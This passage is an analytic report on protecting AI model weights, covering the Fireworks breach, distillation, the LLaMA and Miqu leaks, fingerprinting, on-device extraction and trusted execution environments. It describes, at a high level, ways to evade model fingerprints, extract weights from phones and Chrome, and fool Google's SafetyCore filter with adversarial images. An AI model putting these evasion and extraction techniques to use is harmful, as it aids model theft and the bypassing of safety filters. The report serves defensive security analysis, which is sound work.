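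The attackers who breached Fireworks in October do not seem to have been looking for weights. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators blamed a well-known criminal group that was after money. Fireworks linked the attack to "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a company's access to AI models and sell it. Google's security researchers have seen LLMjacking run up more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. Buyers of stolen access can use a capable model without anyone having to move a terabyte of weights.

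RAND puts criminal groups in its OC3 class, well below leading states. This one used valid credentials and then machines at an outside supplier, so it didn't need unusual methods. According to David, an attacker also used Fireworks's credentials to read drivers' licence data that Uber kept in a cloud environment built for Fireworks, without setting off Uber's alerts. By mid-November, Fireworks had not said how the attackers first got its credentials.

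Another case came to light later that month. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had spent months stealing prompts, the text that users send to a model, from three companies that host AI models. The reported thefts did not involve weights. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many such companies, dropped all three.

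### Distillation takes abilities without the weights

Someone may be able to copy a model's capabilities without breaking into the site that stores its weights. Apple reportedly distilled its device models from Gemini under its agreement with Google. A competitor can distill a model without permission by sending it questions from ordinary customer accounts and training its own model on the answers.

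In September 2026, three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and CISA, which is responsible for civilian cybersecurity) accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American AI models on a large scale. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the alleged targets were Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, most of the leading American models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba among the accused companies.

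In talks in July, two months before the advisory, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). They have a point, since distillation is common and not in itself illegal. The American objection is to distillation without permission, and both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

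#### Cost

Suppose a competitor collects 1 million answers of 1,000 tokens each, for a total of 1 billion tokens, or about 4 GB of text. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the answers would cost $10,000. Collecting a hundred times as many would cost $1 million, still a small fraction of the cost of training a leading model.

The competitor also needs a capable model to start from, and the engineers and computing power to train it. A thief with a complete copy needs only enough hardware to run it. Distillation is therefore most useful to companies that are already good at building AI, while theft could give a leading model to a group that could not have built one itself.

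#### Fidelity

A stolen copy of the weights gives the same answers as the original on every subject. A distilled model, which is trained on answers collected from the original, may come close to it on the kinds of task those answers cover and fall well short on others. A small distilled model may be unable to match a much larger original, however many answers it learns from.

Safeguards also affect theft and distillation differently. Gekker and colleagues note that many of a model's safeguards are part of the weights themselves. A thief gets these safeguards along with the dangerous knowledge, and can then train the safeguards away. A distiller can't easily collect answers that the original model refuses to give. But a distiller can return for more answers whenever the developer releases a better model, while a stolen copy doesn't improve by itself.

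The quality of a distilled model also depends on how much of the original model's reasoning the competitor can see. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and another model can learn more from this reasoning than from the answer alone. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw that the security company Xint found in OpenAI's "compaction", a process for condensing long conversations. The flaw let researchers move reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper. To keep outputs small, Thiergart and colleagues suggest deleting the reasoning before an answer leaves the site, which would also give a distiller less to work with.

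#### Detectability

The answers a distiller collects are hard to distinguish from those sent to other users. A service producing 1 million tokens per second sends out about 2.6 trillion a month. The billion tokens in the example would be 0.04% of that, and the competitor could divide them among thousands of accounts.

The developer can still look for patterns, such as many new accounts asking systematic variations of the same questions. It can then close the accounts, check customers' identities more carefully or restrict what they receive. A campaign that takes months gives it time to do this. These measures also inconvenience honest customers, some of whom have good reasons to send many similar requests.

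A copied model may be recognisable later. Bengio and colleagues describe ways to build identifying behaviours into a model or hidden patterns into its weights, and research on detecting whether one model was distilled from another. A pattern in the weights could help identify a stolen copy, but not a distilled model, which has its own weights. The problem of making such marks survive further training is still unsolved, so a careful thief might be able to remove them.

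## Why more licit holders make a leak more likely

A developer that keeps its weights at two or three sites has to trust its own staff and perhaps a cloud company's. If it also gives copies to customers, researchers or phone owners, it has to trust them as well, because any of them could leak the weights.

### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose holder number i has a chance p_i of leaking the weights in a given year. The chance that this holder doesn't leak them is 1 − p_i. If the holders act independently, multiplying these chances together gives the chance that nobody leaks. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

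P = 1 − ∏(1 − p_i)

P is the chance that at least one holder leaks the weights during the year, and ∏ means "multiply together for every holder". If each of n holders has the same chance p of leaking them, the formula becomes P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Holders | Chance that each one leaks in a year | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 63% |
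| 100 million | 1 in 10 billion | 1% |

The first row could describe a model that a developer shares with a few dozen business customers, each with a few dozen staff who can read the file. A 9.5% annual risk of a leak grows to 39% over five years.

In the second row, each holder is a hundred times more trustworthy, but there are a thousand times as many of them. On average there is one leak a year. Some years have none and others have several, which is why P is 63% and not 100%.

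The last row shows that keeping the yearly risk of a leak below 1% with 100 million holders requires each holder's yearly chance of leaking the weights to be below about 1 in 10 billion. At that limit, the whole group would leak the weights about once a century.

These chances are only illustrations, because nobody has measured how often holders leak weights.

### Which holders matter

Some holders are more likely to leak the weights than others, but the chance of a leak depends far more on their total risk than on how that risk is divided among them. Suppose that ten of a million holders each have a 1 in 20 chance of leaking the weights and the rest would never do so. The chance of a leak is 40%. If the same total risk were spread evenly over all million holders, the chance would be 39%. The holders who would never leak the weights do not reduce the risk from the other ten.

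Most phone owners couldn't read a protected copy of the weights even if they wanted to, so the risk of a leak depends on how many people are both able and willing to extract them. That number may be tiny, but the developer can't reduce it by selling fewer phones, since anyone with the skills can buy one. Going from 1 million phones to 100 million may therefore add few capable attackers.

The formula also assumes that leaks by different holders are independent. This is clearly wrong for phones, because they share the same software and a flaw in one usually affects them all. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone publishes an easy way to extract the weights. If that happens, each of a million owners has a 1 in 100,000 chance of using it and sharing the result. If it doesn't, each owner's chance of leaking the weights is 1 in a billion.

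Averaged over both possibilities, each owner's chance is about 1 in a million, the same as in the second row of the table. But the chance of at least one leak is about 10% instead of 63%, and almost all of that risk comes from the 10% chance that someone publishes a method. So for device copies, the strength of the protection may be a better guide to the risk of a leak than the number of devices.

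### One broken DVD player

Every device of the same kind carries the same weights, so one successful extraction exposes the model. The film industry had a similar problem with DVDs. It encrypted the discs with a system called CSS, and each licensed manufacturer received secret keys to build into its players. Every disc held about 400 copies of its own key, each encrypted with a different player key, so that any licensed player could unlock the disc.

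In 1999, programmers extracted a key from a software DVD player made by Xing and released DeCSS, a free program that could decrypt ordinary DVDs. The DVDs' encryption, CSS, also turned out to be weak, and others soon worked out many more player keys. The industry could leave a compromised key off new discs, but it could not change the discs people already owned.

Almost all DVD owners had neither the skill nor the wish to break CSS, the encryption on DVDs, but that didn't protect it. Once DeCSS was available, they could decrypt DVDs without that skill. Unlike DVD makers, AI developers can send phones a new model with new keys. But someone who decrypts a model once has all of it, whereas a DVD pirate still had to get hold of each film.

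### LLaMA, 2023

The best-known leak of model weights began with holders the developer had approved. In February 2023, Meta offered researchers LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta considered applications from universities, governments, civil society groups and industry laboratories case by case. The licence ruled out commercial use.

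Within days, someone posted the models as a torrent on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Torrents let people download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. The leaker had accidentally included their personal download link from Meta. An independent AI researcher known online as shawwn (2023) found the link and publicised it because it was almost 20 times faster than the torrent.

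Meta closed the link within two hours. By shawwn's timestamps, a complete copy was up on another company's servers 75 minutes later. The storage service shawwn picked charges nothing for outgoing data, which removed the main cost of giving away such large files. In an interview with The Verge, shawwn guessed that thousands of people had downloaded the models from there.

Meta sent takedown requests, and at least one copy on the code-sharing site GitHub went offline. Meta told Vice that it stood by its way of sharing models with researchers. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley disagreed. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, they wrote that Meta should have known the models would spread widely and asked how many researchers it had approved (U.S. Senate, 2023).

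Public accounts of the leak don't give the number of researchers who had access. If it was 1,000, a 1 in 1,400 chance of each researcher leaking the models in those first days would have made a leak more likely than not. Few vetting processes could reliably screen out a risk that small.

### Miqu, 2024

The second leak came from a much smaller group. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a 70-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. People soon noticed that the model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models and scored close to GPT-4 on at least one test.

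Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was an old one of the company's. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes Mensch blaming "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". Mistral had given the model to only a few customers. Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", and Mistral didn't demand that Hugging Face remove the files.

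Miqu shows why a developer should count holders by the number of people with access, not the number of contracts. The customer was a single holder on paper, but everyone at the company who could read the file was a holder too, and Mistral had probably never met most of them.

Mensch also said that the leaked copy was quantised and watermarked. Quantisation made the file easier to share, and someone soon posted a version converted back to the usual format. The watermark may have helped Mistral trace the copy to its customer, but Mensch did not say so.

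Two leaks are too few to estimate a leak rate. Meta said it had shared earlier language models in the same way, and Vice called LLaMA the first leak of its kind from a major technology company, so restricted sharing doesn't always fail quickly. No similar leak from 2025 or 2026 seems to have become public. In November 2026, *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) still used LLaMA and Miqu as its examples. The Fireworks break-in that year was a theft by outsiders. But a quiet leak to one buyer, like a theft, might never become public.

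### Licences and vetting

A developer can try to make each holder less likely to leak the weights. The simplest way is a licence that forbids sharing, backed by the threat of a lawsuit. This probably deters large companies more than anonymous individuals.

NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, notes that licences for AI models can be hard to enforce and that takedown requests work better for some models than for others. People usually run large models in commercial data centres, which respond to legal demands. A model small enough for a phone or laptop needs no data centre, so the models that developers put on devices would also be the hardest to suppress by legal means.

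Licences also most restrict the people who would have behaved responsibly anyway. After the LLaMA leak, researchers at Stanford University built Alpaca, a version that followed instructions better. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, they withheld its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta, but anyone willing to ignore the licence could use the leaked LLaMA weights.

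The developer can also check people before giving them a copy. NTIA describes access for vetted researchers as a middle option between secrecy and full release. But vetting takes staff time for every applicant, so it is impractical for everyone who buys a phone with the weights on it.

### A different fingerprint in each copy

The third deterrent is the risk of getting caught. The developer makes a different small, secret change, called a fingerprint, to each copy and records who received it. If a leaked copy turns up, the developer reads its fingerprint and looks up who received that copy.

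One kind of fingerprint is a secret question with an odd answer. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, trained a model to give particular answers to thousands of ordinary-looking questions. The answers are hard to choose, because other models will also give an answer that is too likely, and learning one that is too strange damages the model. To get sensible answers that few people would expect, they set aside the most likely words that together make up 80% of the probability and picked one of the next three at random.

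This method added 24,576 fingerprints to an 8-billion-parameter model with little loss of quality. A developer needs many fingerprints because testing a suspect model may reveal the question used, and whoever runs the model can then block it. Having many also reduces the risk of a false accusation. By the paper's formula, an unrelated model has less than a 1 in a million chance of giving the expected answers to 60 out of 100 questions.

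Liu and colleagues designed their fingerprints for models made of experts, the kind that Apple's largest device model belongs to. Each licensee gets a code of 16 symbols, and each symbol has four possible values, which allows about 4.3 billion codes. The method has three steps:

1. The developer trains 64 small sets of weight changes, one for each value at each position.
2. For each new licensee, it adds the 16 sets that spell out that licensee's code.
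3. To read a suspect copy, it enters a secret phrase for each position and checks which expert the model uses. The choice of expert reveals the symbol.

The training took one to two hours on a single accelerator for the two models timed, and each new copy then took 0.6 to 3.2 seconds to prepare. In tests with up to 10,000 licensees, the method identified every unaltered copy. It recovered the full code from a model's output text alone in 234 of 240 trials. The fingerprinted models kept about 97% of the originals' accuracy on four tests.

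It should be possible to give each phone's copy its own fingerprint. At 3.2 seconds each, fingerprinting 100 million copies would take one desktop computer about ten years, or a thousand computers less than four days. But the company keeps large downloads cheap by sending everyone the same file, and it could no longer do that. Nobody seems to have tested fingerprints on anywhere near this many copies.

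### How a leaker can weaken a fingerprint

#### Further training and pruning

Further training may damage a model's fingerprints. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues inserted 8,192 fingerprints into a model and found that just over 60% survived some ordinary further training. The thousands that remained are far more than a developer needs to recognise its model.

Liu and colleagues could still read at least 98% of the symbols after further training, but they trained for only 300 steps of two examples each. Deleting the least-used half of the experts in the fingerprinted layers did more harm, and they could then identify between 12% and 73% of copies, depending on the model. They identified every copy when they looked for their changes directly in the weights.

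Brown and colleagues spread their own mark across randomly chosen weights in one layer of a model and found that further training barely weakened it. They suggest that such marks could help a company work out when and where a theft happened.

#### Hiding the weights behind a service

The developer can inspect the weights directly only if it can get the file. This is easy if a leaker posts the file publicly, as with LLaMA and Miqu, but harder if a buyer runs the model privately and only lets customers send it questions.

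Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, tested ten fingerprinting methods in this second situation. They evaded eight of the methods every time, another 94% of the time and the last 65% of the time. One of the eight was the odd-answers method, which some of the same researchers had invented.

In one of their attacks, the person running a fingerprinted model simply blocks the most likely first word of each reply and uses a less likely one. This removes the secret answer, because the model gives that answer an unusually high probability. Customers may hardly notice the change, since replies to most ordinary questions could start with any of several words. The November 2026 method from Liu and colleagues appeared too late to be included in these tests.

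A developer might also look for traces of its model in published text. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a mark in the weights that carries over into everything the model writes. The method detected 92.5% of marked texts on average, with false alarms on 1% of others. Liu and colleagues got much worse results with the method on their own models, reading only 18.5% of the code symbols on average, though this is a different measure. Even if the developer detects the mark, it learns which model wrote the text but not who leaked the model.

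#### Combining copies

Two holders can also average their copies weight by weight, which mixes the two fingerprints wherever they differ. Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this on image-generating models in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*. With four existing fingerprinting methods, they could match the combined model's pictures to a particular colluder only 41–53% of the time, and the pictures looked as good as before.

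Their own defence makes the combined model useless. Before sending out a copy, they shuffle, rescale and flip the signs of some of its weights in a way that leaves its pictures unchanged. Each copy works, but the weights of different copies no longer line up, so averaging two copies ruins the pictures. On a standard measure of picture quality, where lower is better, the combined model's score rose from 24 to 80. Colluders might be able to realign the weights before averaging them. Liu and colleagues describe a way to undo similar rearrangements in language models, although it relies on having the original model for comparison.

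Liu and colleagues try to identify the colluders instead. Averaging leaves the symbols that the colluders' codes share unchanged, and the other symbols still show which values were averaged. The table gives the largest group in which Liu and colleagues could identify every colluder in every trial.

| Sets of weight changes | 100 licensees | 1,000 licensees | 10,000 licensees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
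| 64 | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| 192 | 64 | 50 | 20 |

Longer codes or more possible values make colluders easier to catch, but adding licensees makes them harder to catch, because different groups become more likely to produce the same mixture. With 10,000 licensees and the shortest code, the method couldn't reliably catch even two people working together. Phone makers have thousands of times more customers than that. Collusion is also much easier with phones than with business customers, since one person can buy several phones.

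### What catching a leaker achieves

A fingerprint identifies the leaked copy, but not necessarily the person who leaked it. The licensee may have been hacked, or the phone may have been stolen or bought second-hand for cash. With a business customer, the developer can at least start from a contract, a list of employees and probably some access logs.

Fewer people will leak a model if they believe they will be caught. Suppose fingerprints made every holder ten times less likely to leak, though nobody has measured the effect. If 1,000 holders each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking in a year without fingerprints, adding them would cut the yearly risk of a leak from 9.5% to 1%. If 100 million holders each had a 1 in a million chance without fingerprints, a leak would still be almost certain with them. Fingerprints are therefore much more useful for a model shared with a few hundred companies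 than for one on every phone.

After a leak, the developer can sue the person responsible and stop sending them new versions, but it can't get the leaked version back. That version will lose its value only as better models become available.

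## How weights are taken from phones and computers

An attacker has to get into a guarded site without anyone noticing, but may already own the phone or computer that holds the weights. *LLM for Mobile* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the attack surface of language models on devices as "much larger" than in the cloud, because attackers can easily get hold of the devices.

### The owner as attacker

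An owner can disconnect a phone from the internet, take it apart and work on it for years with practically no risk that the developer will notice. Whether the owner can extract the weights then depends only on the device's protections and the owner's skill. At a guarded site, by contrast, the developer is more likely to notice an attack the longer it takes.

An attacker can also try again on another phone after a failure, whereas at a data centre the first failed attempt might bring a security team. Suppose a method of extraction (recovering usable weights from a device meant to keep them secret) works 1 time in 20 and otherwise destroys the phone. At $600 a phone, the attacker would need 20 phones on average, or $12,000, which is slightly more than the budget of RAND's OC2 class. The odds would probably improve with practice.

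A phone's operating system normally stops its owner from reading protected files or another app's memory. But owners can sometimes remove these restrictions, which is called jailbreaking. *TZ-LLM* (2025), a paper on protecting language models on phones, treats users as untrusted for this reason.

An attacker who owns the device has the hardware, the passcode and as much time as they like. Other attackers have less access. The operating system confines a malicious app to its own files and memory, so the app needs a flaw in the system to reach weights held elsewhere on the device. A thief or a dishonest repair technician has the hardware but may not have the passcode.

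### From download to output

The table follows the weights through a device. It assumes that the developer encrypts the file but uses no special hardware protection.

| Stage | Who could reach the weights | Missing defence from a guarded site |
|---|---|---|
| Download | The owner | A short list of approved holders, and an egress limit |
| Storage | The owner, or a thief who can unlock the device | Locked rooms, and a second person's approval for access |
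| Decryption | An owner who has jailbroken the device | Keys on machines that the attacker can't touch |
| Memory | The same owner, or a malicious app that has taken over the operating system | Staff who investigate unfamiliar programs |
| Accelerator | Someone with the opened device and measuring equipment | Guards, and searches for unauthorised equipment |
| Output | The owner, and any app with permission to use the model (answers only) | Logs, usage limits, and accounts that the developer can close |

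#### Download and storage

A developer that stores weights on users' devices wants the whole file to reach as many machines as possible, which is the opposite of what an egress limit is for. Google's *Model management in Chrome* says, for example, that Chrome keeps downloading Gemini Nano in the background if the user closes the tab that started the download. If the user closes the browser and reopens it within 30 days, the download resumes. Some features also need small sets of add-on weights, which Chrome downloads with the main model.

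Once the weights are on a device, how easily they can be taken depends mostly on whether the file is encrypted. The owner of a computer can copy an unencrypted file like any other. On a phone, the operating system may block the owner's access to the file, but many apps include their models in the installation package, which anyone can unpack on a computer.

#### Decryption and memory

Encryption protects the weights only while an attacker can't get the key, and a device that runs the model offline must be able to use the key. Apple lets app developers encrypt their models, and its servers send the key when the user first opens the app. In *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, the security consultant Pastuszak (2026) describes trying to obtain the key. The attempt failed because Apple heavily disguises the software that fetches and uses the key. This shows that breaking the system takes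 more than casual effort, though one person's failure doesn't prove that the system is secure.

After decryption, the weights are in memory in a form the processor can calculate with. Stronger encryption of the file does not protect them at this point. Trusted execution environments and disguised weights are attempts to do so.

#### Accelerator and output

Someone who has opened the device can also measure its chip's power use, electromagnetic emissions and computation time. These "side channels" depend on the calculations the chip is doing, so they can reveal something about the model. *SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* (2024) reviewed such attacks, ran experiments on a commercial AI chip and found practical limitations. Timing attacks on phone graphics chips have identified a network's architecture with 97–100% accuracy, but the attacker still needs the weights.

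The last stage exposes the model's answers rather than its weights, but the answers can be useful too. Pastuszak never got the key, but he made the running app apply its encrypted model to inputs he chose. The Next Web's *Apple's real AI story isn't Siri* reports that Apple even invites developers to use its on-device language model directly in their apps.

An owner could therefore collect answers for distillation without paying for them. A phone producing 30 tokens per second would need just over a year to produce a billion tokens, and a hundred such phones would need about four days. But this would only copy a small model, and someone who wants a small model can usually download an open one.

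### Android apps in 2020

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) was the first large study of how well apps protect their models, and is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found models in 1,468 of them. Of those apps, 602 (41%) didn't encrypt their models at all. Only 26% of the Google Play apps with models encrypted them, compared with 59% and 66% in the Chinese stores.

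Sun and colleagues then tested the encryption by running apps on their own phones and using widely available software to look for decrypted models in memory. They chose 82 apps but could get the AI features to run in only 29, partly because some apps required a local phone number or bank account. They recovered models from 18 of the 29, or 62%, although the paper gives 66%.

This percentage can't be generalised to all encrypted apps, because the sample was small and, for the Chinese stores, the researchers favoured widely used models. They also kept their method simple and allowed only two hours per app, so a more determined attacker might have recovered more.

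Most of the decrypted models stayed in memory, complete and readable, after the app had finished using them. One loan app encrypted each of its models, packed them into a single file and encrypted that file again. Sun and colleagues still recovered the models, because the app had to remove every layer of encryption before it could use them.

Many apps also shared models bought from the same supplier. One model, which checks whether a camera is pointed at a live person or a photograph, appeared in 81 apps. Because of this sharing, the 18 successful extractions affected 347 apps. As with DVDs, even the best protection in one app didn't help if another app exposed the same model.

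Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major companies, and five replied. One hadn't realised that its models could leak. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of these was waiting for better hardware.

The recovered models were tiny by today's standards. The largest listed in the paper was 20 MB, and most did jobs such as tracking faces or reading identity cards. App developers had added them to ordinary apps. Apple and Google now build their language models into the operating system or browser, and can protect them in ways that app developers could not in 2020.

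### What later studies add

*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 61 studies published between 2019 and 2025, 17 on attacks and 44 on defences. In the largest attack study, *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, Nayan, Guo and colleagues analysed more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models.

Nayan and colleagues also found that the more advanced attacks, which target memory and side channels, often failed on real apps even when they had worked in a laboratory. Copying an unprotected file is still the practical method for most attackers, so a developer that encrypts its models properly will stop many of them.

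However, an attacker may be able to use a model without extracting its weights. DeMistify, another study in the review, describes a tool that finds and reuses the parts of an app that run its model. The tool worked on 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (83%), including some that checked for a valid licence. Pastuszak did something similar by hand on an iPhone app. The attacker gets a working model but still depends on the app's code, and can't easily retrain the model or move it to other hardware.

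Research on defences doesn't closely match research on attacks. Of the 44 defence studies, 27 are about preventing model theft. None covers adversarial attacks, in which someone makes small changes to an input so that the model gets it wrong, although 6 of the 17 attack studies do.

The percentages in the review's table can't be compared with one another, because some count recovered models and others count fooled classifiers or correctly identified people. The highest figure for attacks that make a service unavailable is 21%, and it measures the extra battery power used, not success. The table therefore doesn't support Tsiatsikas and colleagues' conclusion that every category of attack includes at least one that is 93% effective or better.

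Having a model's weights makes adversarial attacks on it much easier. In one reviewed study, researchers converted models from real apps into a form they could analyse in full. Their attacks then succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 10% for attacks that used only the models' outputs.

### Google's image filter

SafetyCore, a service that Google added to Android in November 2024, checks images for nudity and other sensitive content. When it detects such content, Google Messages blurs the image and shows a warning. The check runs on the phone, so Google never receives the picture.

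Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), in *Breaking SafetyCore*, found the model on a Pixel 6 as an unencrypted file in a standard format. Google had quantised the weights to 8 bits, which makes some kinds of analysis harder, but the researchers could still closely approximate the original values. The reconstructed model behaved almost exactly like the one on the phone.

They then used the model to work out how to fool the filter. The classifier turns an image into scores, and here a score above 0.5 meant sensitive content. Someone who has the weights can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the score. Thousands of these changes, each too small to see, can together move the score across 0.5.

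Guyomard and colleagues changed three harmless pictures in this way and sent them to an Android phone, where Google Messages blurred all three. They say the same method can stop the filter from recognising explicit images, but for ethical reasons they did not show an example. The published pictures therefore demonstrate only false alarms, but there is little reason to doubt that the method would also cause missed detections, since that involves moving the same score in the opposite direction.

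Google ships the same model to all Android devices, so an image that fools the model on one phone should fool it on others with the same version. If a filter ran only at a guarded site, an attacker would have to send it many test images, and the developer could notice the pattern and close the account. An attacker who has a copy of the filter can do all the testing in private.

Guyomard and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the kinds of images Google had used for training, but failed. They suspect that the training images were too varied.

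### Google's and Apple's language models

People have also taken Google's on-device language model out of Chrome. Around mid-2024, a Hugging Face user uploaded a copy titled *gemini nano extracted from chrome*, with a 1.78 GB weights file and a few small configuration files. If each weight takes 4 bits, the weights file holds about 3.6 billion parameters.

The copy ran outside Chrome with free software from Google. The uploader first thought it was a raw model that would not be "very coherent", then noticed it had some training in following instructions. Someone else converted a version from a June 2024 test release of Chrome into a format that many AI tools can read. The conversion took 7 hours and 20 minutes on a computer with 32 GB of memory, according to *Gemini Nano Safetensors*, the page for that copy.

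Chrome kept Gemini Nano's weights in an ordinary file, so extracting them didn't require breaking into a phone or defeating strong encryption. These extractions are therefore weak evidence of how well Google protects the copies on Android phones. The loss was probably modest, because Gemini Nano is a small model and comparable open models were already available.

No copy of the weights of Apple's language model seems to have become public, but people have published other parts of Apple's system. *6th August 2024* (Willison, 2024) discusses Apple's instructions to its models, which had recently become public and included "Do not hallucinate." Later, the developer BlueFalconHD released safety files that Apple had encrypted, in *Decrypted Generative Model Safety Files for Apple Intelligence*. These files are separate from the weights.

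The weights are not hard to find on a Mac. In *Can I delete two cryptex files associated with Apple Intelligence*, a question on Apple's user forum, someone trying to free up disk space lists a 1.5 GB file whose name identifies it as a 3-billion-parameter language model. This person found the file, but nothing in the post suggests that they could read it.

As with thefts from guarded sites, someone could have extracted the weights and kept them secret, even if no copy is public. Hobbyists would probably publish any weights they extracted, but they can already download open models of about the same size, so they have little to gain from a difficult extraction beyond the challenge. A much more capable model on the same phones would attract more serious attempts.

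### Why updates help less than usual

Fixing a flaw that lets people extract model weights prevents further extractions on updated devices but has no effect on weights already taken. A late fix therefore helps less than it does in ordinary software, where it removes most of the danger because attackers can no longer use the flaw against updated devices. *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*, another upload from 2024, was still online in July 2026, long after Chrome had switched to newer versions of the model.

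Some devices also never get the fix. Chrome checks for new versions of Gemini Nano when the browser starts, so a computer that stays off or offline keeps the old one. If 95% of the 140 million or more Android devices that offer Gemini Nano installed a fix, about 7 million would remain vulnerable, and an attacker needs only one of them. The attacker could also keep a phone offline or buy an old one that no longer receives updates.

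The developer can still protect its next model by sending the new weights only to devices that have the fix. Owners of older phones would then miss out on new features, which gives the developer a commercial reason to send the weights to some devices without the fix. If the flaw is in the chip, software may not be able to fix it, and the developer might have to exclude every device with that chip.

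Updates help more against attackers who want to fool a model than against those who want to use a copy of it. Guyomard and colleagues note that images made to fool one version of SafetyCore may not fool the next. Google could therefore make an attacker's existing images useless by releasing a new filter, although the attacker could extract that one too. A stolen language model keeps working no matter what the developer changes on the phones it came from.

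## How far encryption and hardware can protect weights on a user's device

Encryption stops someone from copying a usable weights file off a phone. But the device must decrypt the weights to run the model, and someone who can read its memory at that moment can copy them without breaking the encryption.

Giving every phone its own key doesn't help much, because every phone's file holds the same weights. Methods such as homomorphic encryption can calculate directly with encrypted numbers, but *TZ-LLM* notes that these methods slow models down considerably, especially on phones.

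A developer therefore has to protect the weights while the device is using them. The developer can run the whole model in a part of the processor that the owner can't look into, or use ordinary hardware for most of the computation, with the weights disguised.

### How a trusted execution environment works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) hides its code and data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Many phones use TrustZone, a TEE technology from the chip designer Arm. It divides the phone into a normal world, which runs Android and ordinary apps, and a secure world, which runs a small separate operating system and a few trusted programs. The hardware blocks software in the normal world from accessing the secure world's memory. It also blocks other components that can read memory directly, such as the accelerator.

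*TZ-LLM* describes how weights can reach the secure world without appearing in readable form anywhere else:

1. The phone stores the weights encrypted with a model key.
2. It stores the model key encrypted with a second key, which the hardware protects and only the secure operating system can use.
3. The secure operating system decrypts the model key and gives it only to the trusted program that runs the model.
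4. That program decrypts the weights inside protected memory, runs the model and sends out the answer.

Jailbreaking the phone gives the owner control of only the normal world. The 2020 study of Android apps found decrypted models by searching the memory of ordinary apps, but that search would find nothing here.

The secure world also has much less code, so it should contain fewer flaws. According to *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the Linux kernel, the core of Android, has 40 million lines of code and 9,756 reported vulnerabilities. The secure operating system that *TZ-LLM* uses has about 17,000 lines, though a flaw in them could still expose the weights.

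### Checking a device from a distance

A TEE is useful to a developer only if the weights go to a real one. An attacker could write a program that imitates a TEE and asks the developer's server for the model key. Remote attestation is a way to tell the two apart. In outline, it works like this:

1. When a program starts in the TEE, the chip computes its hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program.
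2. The chip signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer has certified as belonging to a genuine chip.
3. The device sends the signed report to the developer's server, along with a public key whose private half exists only inside the TEE.
4. The server checks the manufacturer's certificate, whether the chip's own software is up to date, and whether the hash matches the program the developer expects.
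5. If everything matches, the server encrypts the model key with the TEE's public key and sends it.

The device can then keep the model key in the TEE and run the model offline.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that with a trusted execution environment (TEE), one party runs the chip, another secures it and a third controls the data. In a data centre, these are the cloud company, the chip maker and the customer. For weights on a phone, they are the phone's owner, the chip maker and the AI developer, so the developer has to rely on the chip maker to protect the weights from the owner.

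The weak point is the signing key in step 2. Anyone who extracted it from one genuine chip could sign reports for a TEE that doesn't exist, and the developer's server would send them the model key.

### Running the whole model inside the TEE

Phone makers designed TEEs for small jobs such as managing passwords and keys. They usually set aside a little memory for the secure world when the phone starts, and they leave the accelerator to the normal world. A language model needs much more than this. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, takes up about 8 GB at 8 bits per weight, and *TZ-LLM* says phones have at most 24 GB of memory. Permanently reserving 8 GB would leave too little memory for everything else.

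The phone could instead protect the memory only while someone is using the model. But TrustZone can protect at most eight blocks of memory, and each must be contiguous. Free memory on a busy phone is scattered, so the operating system first has to move other apps' data out of the way. In *TZ-LLM*'s tests, starting Llama-3-8B from scratch in the secure world added 11.6 seconds. Clearing the memory took up to 4.2 seconds of this, starting the software 2.3 seconds and decrypting the weights 0.9 seconds. Reading the file took most of the rest.

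The missing accelerator is an even bigger problem. Without it, the model took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt. The accelerator makes this step 12.5 times faster, which would cut the time to about 13 seconds.

#### Loading weights just in time

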